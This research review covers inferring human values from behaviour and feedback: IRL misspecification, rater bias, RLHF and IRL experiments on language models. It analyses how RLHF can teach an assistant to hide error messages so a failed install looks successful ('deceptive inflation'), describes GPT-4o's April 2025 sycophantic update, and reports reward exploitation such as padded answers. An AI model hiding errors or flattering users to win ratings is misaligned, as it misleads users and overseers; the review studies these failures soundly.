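In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors each standard model can tolerate. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour has no guarantee if the assumption is wrong in any way. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will still find the best policy as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the learner also has to rank all the other policies correctly, it can tolerate only a wrong value of the rationality parameter β.

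A wrong β only rescales the reward, so it is harmless here. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point. It adds that if an expert's behaviour fits a reward function close to her true one, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as her own behaviour would.

A wrong discount factor is more serious. Suppose a thorough reply is worth 1.5 to the supervisor and a short one is worth 1, but the thorough one takes a step longer. With γ = 0.9, the thorough reply is worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so she should write it. But she is impatient and acts as if γ were 0.6, which makes the thorough reply seem worth only 0.9, so she sends the short one more often than not. An assistant that knows a short reply is worth 1 and assumes γ = 0.9 divides the thorough reply's apparent value of 0.9 by 0.9 and infers that it is also worth 1.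 Because the assistant wrongly concludes that she values the two replies equally, it will have no reason to prefer the thorough one even if it can write either instantly.

Skalse and Abate proved that none of the standard models guarantees the correct optimal policies when the discount factor or the assumed effects of actions are wrong. They supposed that small errors of this kind would do little harm, but their proof didn't measure the harm. They measured it in a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), and concluded that very mild errors in a behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

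Skalse and Abate also object to Hong and colleagues measuring error by the distance between reward values. Rewards of 0.01 for reply A and 0 for reply B are numerically close to rewards of 0 for A and 0.01 for B, but A is the better reply under the first pair and B under the second. Rewards of 100 for A and 0 for B are numerically far from rewards of 1 and 0, but A is better under both. Skalse and Abate first remove differences due to potential shaping and redistribution, then scale the two reward functions to the same size and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they are exact opposites. They add that nobody has established how often the condition behind the reassuring bound holds.

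The two sets of results are compatible because one concerns what could happen and the other includes tests of a few natural biases in small tasks. The tests are encouraging for a designer whose assistant does a familiar job under supervision, but much less useful to a designer who needs a guarantee.

### Mistakes that reveal values

Some mistakes make a person's values easier to infer, if the observer has the right model of those mistakes. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a simulated driver with four possible reward functions. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between two other cars whichever reward function she has. If she plans only three, she usually merges too, but when she cares enough about speed she goes off the road to overtake the car in front.

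Suppose an observer knows how far ahead each driver plans and starts by giving each reward function a probability of 25 per cent. After watching the driver who plans three steps ahead, the observer typically gives the true reward function a probability of 50 per cent. For the driver who plans seven steps ahead, that probability stays at 25 per cent, because her driving reveals almost nothing about what she wants.

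Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, in small random decision problems. For seven of them, at some strength of the bias, an observer with a correct model of the bias learned more than it would have from a perfectly rational person.

An observer with the wrong model of a person can do worse than if it had ignored her behaviour. In one grid, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. An observer that treats her as Boltzmann-rational concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the other. But in many cases, even an observer that knew only the kind of bias, and not its strength, did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

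All the people in these tests were simulated because, as Chan and colleagues explain, researchers can't check an inference about a real person without knowing what she really values. They would have to learn this from her behaviour or from what she says, and if they were wrong about her biases, they could stay wrong without noticing.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies already infer on a large scale what people want from their behaviour. Their ranking algorithms typically optimise for engagement, such as clicks, shares and likes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with what users said about the tweets. The study was preregistered and used a timeline with the newest tweets first as the baseline.

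Compared with this baseline, the algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to other groups. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. In the study's 2023 preprint, counting only the first ten tweets in each timeline, Elon Musk gained the most, with 1,236 more appearances under the algorithm than in chronological order. Reuters, with 518 fewer, and *The New York Times*, with 394 fewer, were among the accounts that lost the most.

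An observer who treats clicks as Boltzmann-rational would conclude that users value outrage. The users' answers suggest that outrage gets their attention whether or not they value it. But answers are behaviour too, and people may give the answer that sounds better. The observer can't tell from clicks and answers which of the two is the mistake without a normative assumption. Most people would probably trust the answers here, because it is easy to click on something and regret it.

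Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the same platform, now called X. They annotated the values expressed in posts in the feeds of 715 American users to see whether the feeds matched the values those users said they held. They found a mismatch and trace it to tensions between values in users' own engagement. If that is right, a ranking algorithm that predicted engagement more accurately wouldn't remove the mismatch.

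### Inferring values from other values

Knowing some of a person's values can help an observer recognise her mistakes. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If the observer already knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake is the better explanation.

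The paper's main concern is values that people never get the chance to show. Its author doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. Anyone can still predict this preference, because scorpions threaten things that people are known to care about, such as their health. De Font-Reaulx proposes that AI systems should make the same kind of inference, using

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

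where V(o) is the total value of an outcome o to the person, r(o) is how much she values it for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of another outcome x, according to her own beliefs.

For example, Miriam gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose that having flu is worth −10 to her and avoiding it is worth 0, and that she thinks the vaccine reduces her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. If she doesn't value vaccination for its own sake, its value to her is

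0.05 × (−10) − 0.20 × (−10) = 1.5

A system that sees only her visit to the clinic might conclude that she values vaccination for its own sake. It would then keep recommending vaccination even in a year when the vaccine didn't work, and would have no reason to think she would want to avoid someone with flu.

The proposal is a philosophical argument without an experiment, and Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem still applies to it. Reversing the sign of everything Miriam values makes flu worth 10 and vaccination −1.5, and the values support each other as well as before. A planner that works against those values still sends her to the clinic. The method is useful to an observer who already assumes that people mostly pursue what they value.

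It also leaves open what the system should do when a value depends on a false belief. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI system should help someone smoke if he wants to smoke only because he thinks it is harmless.

### Settling for narrow goals

Another response is to give up on finding all of a person's values. Christiano agrees that IRL can work in a domain where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is about right, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company.

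In an essay on the website Arbital, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, he argues that narrow learning could take people further than it seems. A narrow system might learn that someone is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Where her preferences are unclear or inconsistent, it only has to do as well as a person would and make improvements that people would reliably recognise as improvements. The obvious objection is that people will eventually want AI systems to make plans far better than their own, which takes more than correcting slips that they can recognise. Christiano gives three reasons for thinking that narrow learning could still be enough:

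- Some instrumental goals are useful for almost anything, such as gaining resources, understanding the world and staying in control of AI systems. A system could use all its abilities to pursue these without knowing what people ultimately want.
- A system could learn enough about people's short-term aims to help them avoid errors when they deliberate. What they concluded after long deliberation could then serve as the definition of their values.
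- People with capable assistants may be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans themselves, so helping them with their short-term goals may be all they need.

The first reason still depends on an error model. People who want to stay in control of an AI system may also approve its requests without reading them. A system that treats these approvals as evidence of what they mean by control will learn a weak version of control. But a narrow system can keep collecting data and asking its users questions as circumstances change. A supervisor is also more likely to notice a misunderstanding about Tuesday's appointment than one about her life's goals.

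## When feedback departs from what the supervisor wants

When a supervisor judges a system's behavior directly, her verdicts can be wrong, and a system trained on them will learn her mistakes. Direct supervision therefore still has the problem of separating values from mistakes, even though the system receives her verdicts instead of inferring them from what she does.

### Errors that leave no trace in the log

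Suppose an assistant installs software for a user, who then reads the log and rates the work. The installation succeeds 70 per cent of the time whatever the assistant does. The user rates a success 1 and a visible failure 0, so an assistant that shows her the whole log gets an average rating of 0.7.

The assistant could also suppress the error messages. A failure then leaves a silent log, which she takes to mean that there is a two-in-three chance the installation worked, so she rates it 0.67. The average rating becomes

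0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.9

Suppressing the messages leaves her worse off, because after a failure she has to find the fault without them. If this reduces the value to her by 0.33 each time, the average reduction is 0.1 and the policy's real value is 0.6. Training on her ratings still selects this policy, because 0.9 is more than 0.7.

A learner that models what she saw can do better. It treats the 0.67 as her rating of a probable success, since she didn't know the installation had failed. If it also knows how much the missing messages hurt her, it values hiding errors at 0.6 and showing the log at 0.7, so it shows the log.

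Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a similar installation task and prove a more general result. In their model, the rater sees only part of what happened and forms a belief about the rest. She then compares outcomes by their expected value under that belief, with Boltzmann noise. If the same events always look the same to her, then ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns how good each sequence of events looks. For any policy,

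apparent value = real value + average overestimate − average underestimate

For the policy of hiding errors, this is 0.9 = 0.6 + 0.3 − 0. If the policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower real value than the policy that is best, she must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, which includes hiding errors, and the second overjustification. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They show that DPO has the same problem, since it learns from the same comparisons.

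### What her ratings leave open

The learner in the installation example needed to know how much the missing error messages harmed the user. It couldn't learn this from her ratings, because she never knowingly rated a failure with the errors hidden. Lang and colleagues show that such gaps can be dangerous even for a learner with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs. In their version of the task, a successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant hid errors, so her choices are compatible with reward functions that put an arbitrarily high value on succeeding with the errors hidden.

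They tested this with a simulated rater in four settings. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A learner that knew the rater's beliefs found it in three settings. In one of those three, the feedback didn't determine the answer, and the researchers attribute the success to luck. In the fourth setting, this learner still hid errors. They also prove that when the feedback does determine the values, a small error in the model of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the values.

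*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a rater's beliefs by a few features that matter to her, because nobody forms a detailed belief about everything that might have happened on a computer. Her rating is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly she believes the feature is present. The installation example needs only two features.

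| What she sees | Belief: installed | Belief: failed with errors hidden | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A success message | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A silent log | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| A silent log, with an explanation of what happened | 0 | 1 | −0.33 |

Without the explanation, she never believes that the assistant hid errors, so her ratings can't show how much she minds. One rating of a case that she fully understands is enough to learn this. Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the value of everything the system might do if the features of each possible outcome are a weighted combination of the features she believed she was rating. They suggest using large pretrained models to construct the model of her beliefs, which would only need features that a linear map can translate into hers. Their paper is entirely theoretical and leaves experiments to future work.

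### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can reward the wrong thing even when they can read the whole reply. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

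In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a later account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI described this signal as often useful but partly blamed it, because the update's changes had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal.

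*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it after good results in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given different versions. OpenAI was thus relying on users' immediate reactions both to train the model and to check it, so the check was likely to miss what the training had got wrong. If someone is angry with her employer and ChatGPT tells her to resign, her thumbs-up records how she felt about the advice when she read it, not how she feels a month later. OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

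### Giving biased labels less weight

Some errors of judgment are well known from psychology. In the Linda problem, people read about a woman who cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. Most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every bank teller who is active in the feminist movement is also a bank teller.

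Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to make a reward model learn less from labels like this. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The label then gets its own reliability,

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ sets how much suspected bias it takes to discount a label, and k sets how sharply the discount comes in.

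If three in four raters choose the biased answer, lowering β equally for every label still leaves that answer ahead, but giving labels different values of β can put the minority's answer ahead. Suppose each biased label has β = 0.2 and each correct label has β = 0.9. When the two answers start with equal scores, each label pushes the scores apart in favor of its chosen answer, in proportion to its β. Three biased labels push with a total strength of 0.6 and one correct label with 0.9, so the correct answer ends up ahead.

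Horter and colleagues used questions with known answers and simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times in four. On the larger of two datasets, which covered 29 biases, the model answered correctly 67.6 per cent of the time after training with varying β, compared with 42.4 per cent before this training and about 2 per cent after training with a fixed β. Training with random values of β did no better than training with fixed ones.

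The improvement depended on how accurately the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases it recognised with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For four biases where the judge's accuracy was close to chance, the gain was at most one point.

In this method β depends on which answer the rater chose, so the formula no longer describes how a person chooses. With the values above and a score gap of 1, it gives her a 71 per cent chance of choosing the correct answer and a 45 per cent chance of choosing the biased one, which add up to more than 100 per cent. The method is better understood as a way of combining the judge's opinion with the rater's. The experiments compared it only with fixed and random values of β, so they don't show how much the human labels added to the judge's opinion. The researchers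 also used some questions with known answers to set θ and k, and to reverse the judge's scores for biases where it was consistently wrong. A developer trying to learn what people value won't have such answers.

### Differences that take effort to see

Raters may also miss a difference because finding it takes more effort than they give. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* models each comparison as

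log odds that she prefers y₁ = η + β × ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )

where β is the attention she gives to this comparison and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the more familiar format. An even split between two replies can mean that they are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to notice. A standard reward model gives them similar scores in both cases.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most raters get every comparison right. In the paper's example, replies A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no default tendencies.

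| Comparison | Real difference | Attention β | Share who prefer the better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

The Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these choices are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest because raters can easily see that it is better than C, while A's advantages are harder to see.

Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't correct this ranking. Even when a learner knows how much attention raters paid, inattention makes labels much less informative. Suppose one reply is better than another by 1, and the learner wants at most a 5 per cent chance of picking the wrong one. By the paper's lower bound, it needs at least 4 labels when β is 1 and at least 325 when β is 0.1.

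The paper tests the idea on 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from different language models. No single set of scores for the models fits the votes, even allowing for chance. The misfit is small, though, and could also arise because the votes come from different people and cover different questions.

Its other dataset comes from 25 people who made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice revealed almost nothing about how large the difference was, but response times gave some indication. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The paper therefore recommends recording how long raters take. This could help with comparisons that raters find difficult, but a rater who overlooks a missing step has no reason to slow down.

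### Raters who wear down

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that the same rater may judge differently after a long period of stressful or distressing work. Suppose rested raters prefer a measured reply to an instantly comforting one 60 per cent of the time, and exhausted raters do so 30 per cent of the time. If each group supplies half the labels, the measured reply is preferred in only 45 per cent of them, and the reward model learns to prefer the comforting reply.

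The effects would tend to cancel as labels accumulated if raters' states varied randomly around the rested one, but they don't when working conditions push most raters in the same direction. Checking whether raters agree won't reveal the problem, because they have shifted together.

So far this is only a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer definitions, testable predictions and a plan for auditing publicly available models, but no results. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling rather than from comparing replies.

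### What watching can't reveal

Before correcting for a bias, a developer has to find out that it exists. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when an AI system could detect a bias by observing a user's choices. The user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed with fixed probabilities, which she has to learn from experience. She uses Thompson sampling, drawing a plausible success rate for each option from her current beliefs and picking the option with the highest rate. The AI system sees her choices but not their results.

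Suppose she recognises every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option with a real success rate μ then seems to her to have a rate of

μ + 0.5 × (1 − μ)

so rates of 0.4 and 0.8 look like 0.7 and 0.9. Her choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose options really do succeed at rates of 0.7 and 0.9. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method can tell these two users apart from their choices alone, however long it watches.

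In this case the bias does little harm, because she still learns which option is better. But the proof covers any fixed error rates. A user who usually mistakes failures for successes and vice versa will come to favour the worst option. Her choices will look like those of someone who has found the best one, so opposite explanations fit the same behaviour, as in Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem.

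Intervention helps an observer detect confirmation bias, in which a user is more likely to mistake a failure for a success when she expects the option to succeed. The observer makes her favourite option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, the observer needed 16 rounds to separate the two types well when it made the user stay with the option, and 27 when she was free to switch.

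The two results concern different biases, so they don't show that intervention can reveal the biases that observation can't. Forced failures reveal nothing about some fixed biases, and Biechy and colleagues leave open whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias. They tested no human users. They think that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, and that developers should be prohibited from fabricating outcomes.

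Developers could test raters more openly by telling them that some replies contain planted mistakes and counting how many they catch. This measures how often raters overlook a wrong figure or a missing step. It can't measure whether they give too much weight to a friendly tone unless someone has already decided how much weight is right.

### Means mistaken for ends

Accurate feedback can still mislead a learner that mistakes a means for an end, like the observer who concludes that Miriam values vaccination for its own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* how learning from comparisons can produce this mistake and how much damage it can do.

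Comparisons of short clips invite this mistake, because people care about where a clip ends as well as what happens in it. Marklund and colleagues assume that a person judges a clip by

total reward in the clip + V(end)

where V is the long-run value of the state it ends in. The usual method of reward learning leaves out V(end). They prove that if the clips are single steps, each comparison starts from one state, and the comparisons link all the states, then this method learns V itself, plus a constant. The learned function rewards each state for what it leads to.

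Even a little of this confusion can ruin a policy. Their example has three states and can be pictured as an assistant filling large orders. The assistant waits 100 steps on average for an order. Preparing it takes one step and gives a reward of −1. Delivering it gives a reward of 20, and the assistant goes back to waiting. A full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step. The assistant could also keep preparing the same order forever, for a reward of −1 per step, which is the worst it can do.

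Suppose the learned reward is 90 per cent real reward and 10 per cent long-run value.

| State | Real reward | Long-run value compared with waiting | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparing | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Delivering | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

Under the learned reward, delivering orders earns (0.96 + 19.98) / 102 = 0.21 per step, while preparing one order forever earns 0.96 per step, so the assistant never delivers.

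Potential shaping also rewards progress, but it is harmless because the agent loses the reward when it leaves the promising state and earns nothing extra by staying there. Here the assistant collects the reward again at every step.

Marklund and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top. Their theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar failures wherever the best outcomes can't happen often and an unrewarding step towards them is easy to repeat.

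A learner could avoid the mistake by including V(end) in its model of the rater, but it would have to separate reward from value very accurately. In the ordering example, a modest error in the reward for one step adds up for as long as the assistant stays there. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in modelling a rater do little damage, but their bound applies to the total value of an episode with a fixed length.

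### Who decides what counts as a mistake

A learner can correct flawed feedback by interpreting it if it knows how the rater went wrong, but it can't learn this from her ratings alone. In the experiments, the researchers provided the necessary information. Lang and colleagues gave their learner the simulated rater's true beliefs, and Horter and colleagues chose questions with known answers. Without such help, the learner again faces the problem of separating values from mistakes, because ratings are behaviour and Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem applies to them too. Lang and Forré give an extreme example, a model of a rater's beliefs with "goodness" as its only feature. This model fits any rater, but a developer would already have to know what the rater values to specify it.

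Some parts of an error model are easier to check than others. A developer can record which lines of the log the rater saw and ask what she thought had happened, but no record can settle whether she was wrong to prefer a comforting reply. Interpreting her feedback is therefore most reliable when she lacked information, and in that case it is often simpler to show her the missing lines and ask again. An AI helper can make this easier by pointing out what she overlooked, if she can trust it.

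Reinterpreting what people say also risks paternalism. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of letting a language model decide what is true despite explicit feedback, but reply that they reinterpret feedback only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence in the Linda problem, where the laws of probability determine the answer. It is weaker for some other tendencies they discuss, such as favouring immediate rewards, because a user who prefers a quick answer now to a better one tomorrow may need it today.

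But taking ratings at face value can also go against what people want. The user who gave the silent log 0.67 wanted working software, and an assistant that learns from her rating to hide errors doesn't help her. A reasonable test is whether she would change her rating if she knew what the assistant knows. A user who lowers her rating after seeing the errors has corrected it herself, but if she learns that a reply was flattery and still prefers it, a system that marks it down is overruling her. The result of the test depends on how someone explains the facts to her. If the assistant explains them, training on her ratings will favour explanations that keep the ratings high.

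## How behaviour and feedback compare in experiments

Researchers first compared behaviour and feedback at scale in video games and simulated robotics, where they could check the results against a known score. Language models have no such score, so researchers mostly use other models to judge the results.

### Games and simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out that IRL and imitation don't directly apply to behaviour that people find hard to demonstrate, such as the backflip that OpenAI's one-legged robot learned. Feedback has a different problem, because an agent may need thousands of hours of practice and nobody can rate all of it. In their experiments, a reward model rated most of the practice, and people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of it.

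Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds. They took three to five seconds per pair, and between 30 minutes and five hours in total. The agent had no access to the task's true reward, which the researchers used only to measure its performance. On eight robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the agent to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward.

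Results were mixed across seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score.

Christiano and colleagues' early system included an explicit model of human error. It modified the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because raters make some mistakes however large the difference between two clips. They also found that people had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips presumably contained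 few such rallies, so the reward model had little data on how bad they were.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added demonstrations to address two weaknesses of comparisons. People can compare only what the agent already does, and their answers provide only a few hundred bits of information an hour. The agent first learned to imitate an expert's recorded games. It then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons of its own play, while continuing to learn from the recordings. A program that knew the game's score answered most of the comparisons, but the researchers repeated some experiments with people.

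Combining imitation with comparisons beat imitation alone in seven of nine games, by the paper's count. Its advantage over comparisons alone varied by game.

| Game | Effect of adding demonstrations to comparisons |
|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | Large gain, with no progress from comparisons alone |
| Hero | Large gain, while extra comparisons without demonstrations didn't help |
| Q\*bert | Better results with 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 and no demonstrations |
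| Beamrider, Breakout, Pong | No significant effect |
| Seaquest | Possibly harmful |
| Enduro | Harmful, probably because the expert played rather badly |

A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, was enough for a significant improvement, and using half worked about as well as using all of them. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

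This is good evidence that the two kinds of data complement each other, but weaker evidence for IRL. The demonstrations mainly helped the agent reach parts of the game it wouldn't have found by itself, and imitation is enough for that. Only one version of the method also used them to learn the reward. It paired clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert's and automatically labelled the expert's as better, which Ibarz and colleagues describe as closely related to a form of IRL. This made a clear difference in Private Eye, where training on comparisons seriously damaged what the agent had learned by imitation unless the reward model also learned from the demonstrations.

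### Errors that build on each other

An imitator's errors compound in long tasks because a mistake can take it into situations that the demonstrator never faced. An imitator that errs in 1 per cent of the demonstrator's situations and never recovers takes an average of 0.53 wrong steps in a 10-step task and 1.97 in a 20-step task. If it always recovered at the next step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

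Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, argue that IRL reduces this problem. A learned reward can score situations that appear in no demonstration, so the policy can train on its own outputs, including its mistakes, and learn what to do after them. For language models, they describe a method that repeats two steps:

1. The current model answers the prompts in the demonstration set, and a reward model learns to score each demonstrated answer above the model's own.
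2. Reinforcement learning trains the model to score well on this reward model, with the usual penalty for drifting.

This is close to RLHF, except that no one compares answers. The method assumes that the demonstration is always better than the model's answer, which becomes less plausible as the model improves. A related method, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), makes the same assumption but adjusts the policy directly, as DPO does.

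Zeng and colleagues tested both methods on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been through SFT. The scores are out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up.

| Model | First answer | Follow-up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.66 | 5.09 | 5.37 |
| SPIN, one round | 6.75 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 3.18 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| IRL, one round | 6.71 | 5.96 | 6.33 |
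| IRL, two rounds | 7.01 | 6.19 | 6.60 |

IRL did best, but probably not because it prevented errors from building up. If it had, its gain over SFT should be larger in the follow-up than in the first answer, but it is slightly smaller (1.10 points compared with 1.35). The comparison with one round of SPIN fits that explanation better, because IRL's whole lead over SPIN comes from the follow-up. A conversation with only two answers is too short to test the explanation properly.

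Compounding errors may matter less for text than for robots. Zeng and colleagues cite a recent result that a policy keeps its guarantee in long tasks if it exactly minimises the SFT loss, with experiments that show no decline in practice. Real training doesn't reach the exact minimum, and they know of no study of how much that shortfall matters. Text is also a simpler environment, because adding a given word always produces the same new text.

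Some of the benefit of IRL may not depend on new outputs. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied IRL to a fixed set of demonstrations. According to Zeng and colleagues, this kept the model's answers diverse while maximising task performance.

### A reward made of eight features

A reward model that learns to distinguish demonstrations from a model's own answers can use any difference between them, including trivial habits of wording. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restrict it to a short list of differences. Their method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight numbers:

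- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both from another language model
- five proportions that show how much of the answer falls under each of five topics
- the answer's length

A simple classifier, called the discriminator, then estimates the probability D that an answer with these features is a demonstration. It gives a weight to each feature, each feature's square and each product of two features. That makes 44 weights, few enough for a developer to inspect. The reward is log D.

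Suppose one kind of answer is four times as common among the demonstrations as among the model's own answers. The ideal discriminator gives it D = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, for a reward of −0.22. A kind that is four times as common among the model's answers as among the demonstrations gets D = 0.2 and a reward of −1.61. Reinforcement learning therefore makes the model produce more of the first kind and less of the second. As the model's answers come to resemble the demonstrations, D approaches 0.5 for both kinds and their rewards become nearly equal. The researchers refit the discriminator to the model's recent answers throughout training.

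The language model GPT-5.1 supplied the demonstrations by answering 2,000 prompts twice, once for adults and once for children. The researchers fitted a separate discriminator for each audience and trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model that already followed instructions. For 400 new prompts per audience, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared Qwen's answers from before and after training. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers excluded pairs where the order changed its verdict.

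| Training | Win rate with 4,000 demonstrations | Win rate with 500 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| PARED after SFT | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| DPO after SFT | 82.0% | – |
| Maximising the two quality scores after SFT | 73.8% | – |

With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED after SFT did best for both audiences. Its lead over DPO is uncertain, because their 95 per cent intervals overlap slightly and each figure compares a trained model with the original model, not with the other trained model. With 500 demonstrations, PARED did better than SFT alone, both with and without SFT beforehand.

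The last row of the table is the most informative about IRL. There, the researchers used the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward and learned nothing further from the demonstrations. The result was worse than SFT alone, which suggests that PARED had learned something from the demonstrations about how to weigh the features. But the order reversed when the researchers repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Maximising the average score after SFT won 75.9 per cent of comparisons, PARED after SFT 61.8 per cent and SFT alone 50.1 per cent. The benefit of inferring the weights from demonstrations therefore depends on the model.

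### What the eight features revealed

The researchers inspected the weights and saw how a model could exploit the reward. When they fitted the discriminator once and then left it unchanged, it gave longer answers a better score. The Qwen model that started from SFT went from averaging 574 tokens per answer to 1,480, though the demonstrations averaged 532. The discriminator came to score the model's answers as more like demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves, but the win rate was only 58.1 per cent.

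With refitting, answers averaged about 648 tokens by the end and the win rate was 85.8 per cent. When the researchers left length out of the features, refitting made little difference, with win rates of 84.6 per cent with it and 83.7 per cent without. Refitting therefore helped mainly by correcting a fault that the length feature had introduced.

Matching the demonstrations more closely also doesn't fully explain PARED's success after SFT. By the paper's measure across all eight features, the Qwen model's answers moved further from the demonstrations during PARED training, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, even though the judge preferred them. Some features moved closer, while others, such as length, moved away. The model may have learned what made the demonstrations good, or the judge may have liked something else that changed.

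Despite the paper's title, no human wrote a demonstration or judged an answer. Two of the eight features are an AI model's ratings of quality, so PARED already contains a kind of direct supervision. Each pair used for DPO consists of a demonstration, which the researchers labelled as preferred, and one of the model's saved answers. The gap between 85.8 and 82.0 per cent is therefore a difference between two ways of using the same demonstrations. It doesn't show how well the model would have done with people's comparisons of its answers.

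### The reward that fine-tuning leaves behind

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, obtain a reward from demonstrations without training a reward model or a discriminator. They compare the model after SFT with the pretrained model it started from:

r(x, y) = log( π_SFT(y | x) / π_pretrained(y | x) )

If SFT raised the probability of an answer from 0.02 to 0.10, the answer's reward is log 5 = 1.61, and if SFT lowered it from 0.10 to 0.02, the reward is −1.61. Further training then pushes the model in the direction SFT already moved it. The reward resembles the one in *Beyond Imitation*, which used a model halfway through SFT as the baseline.

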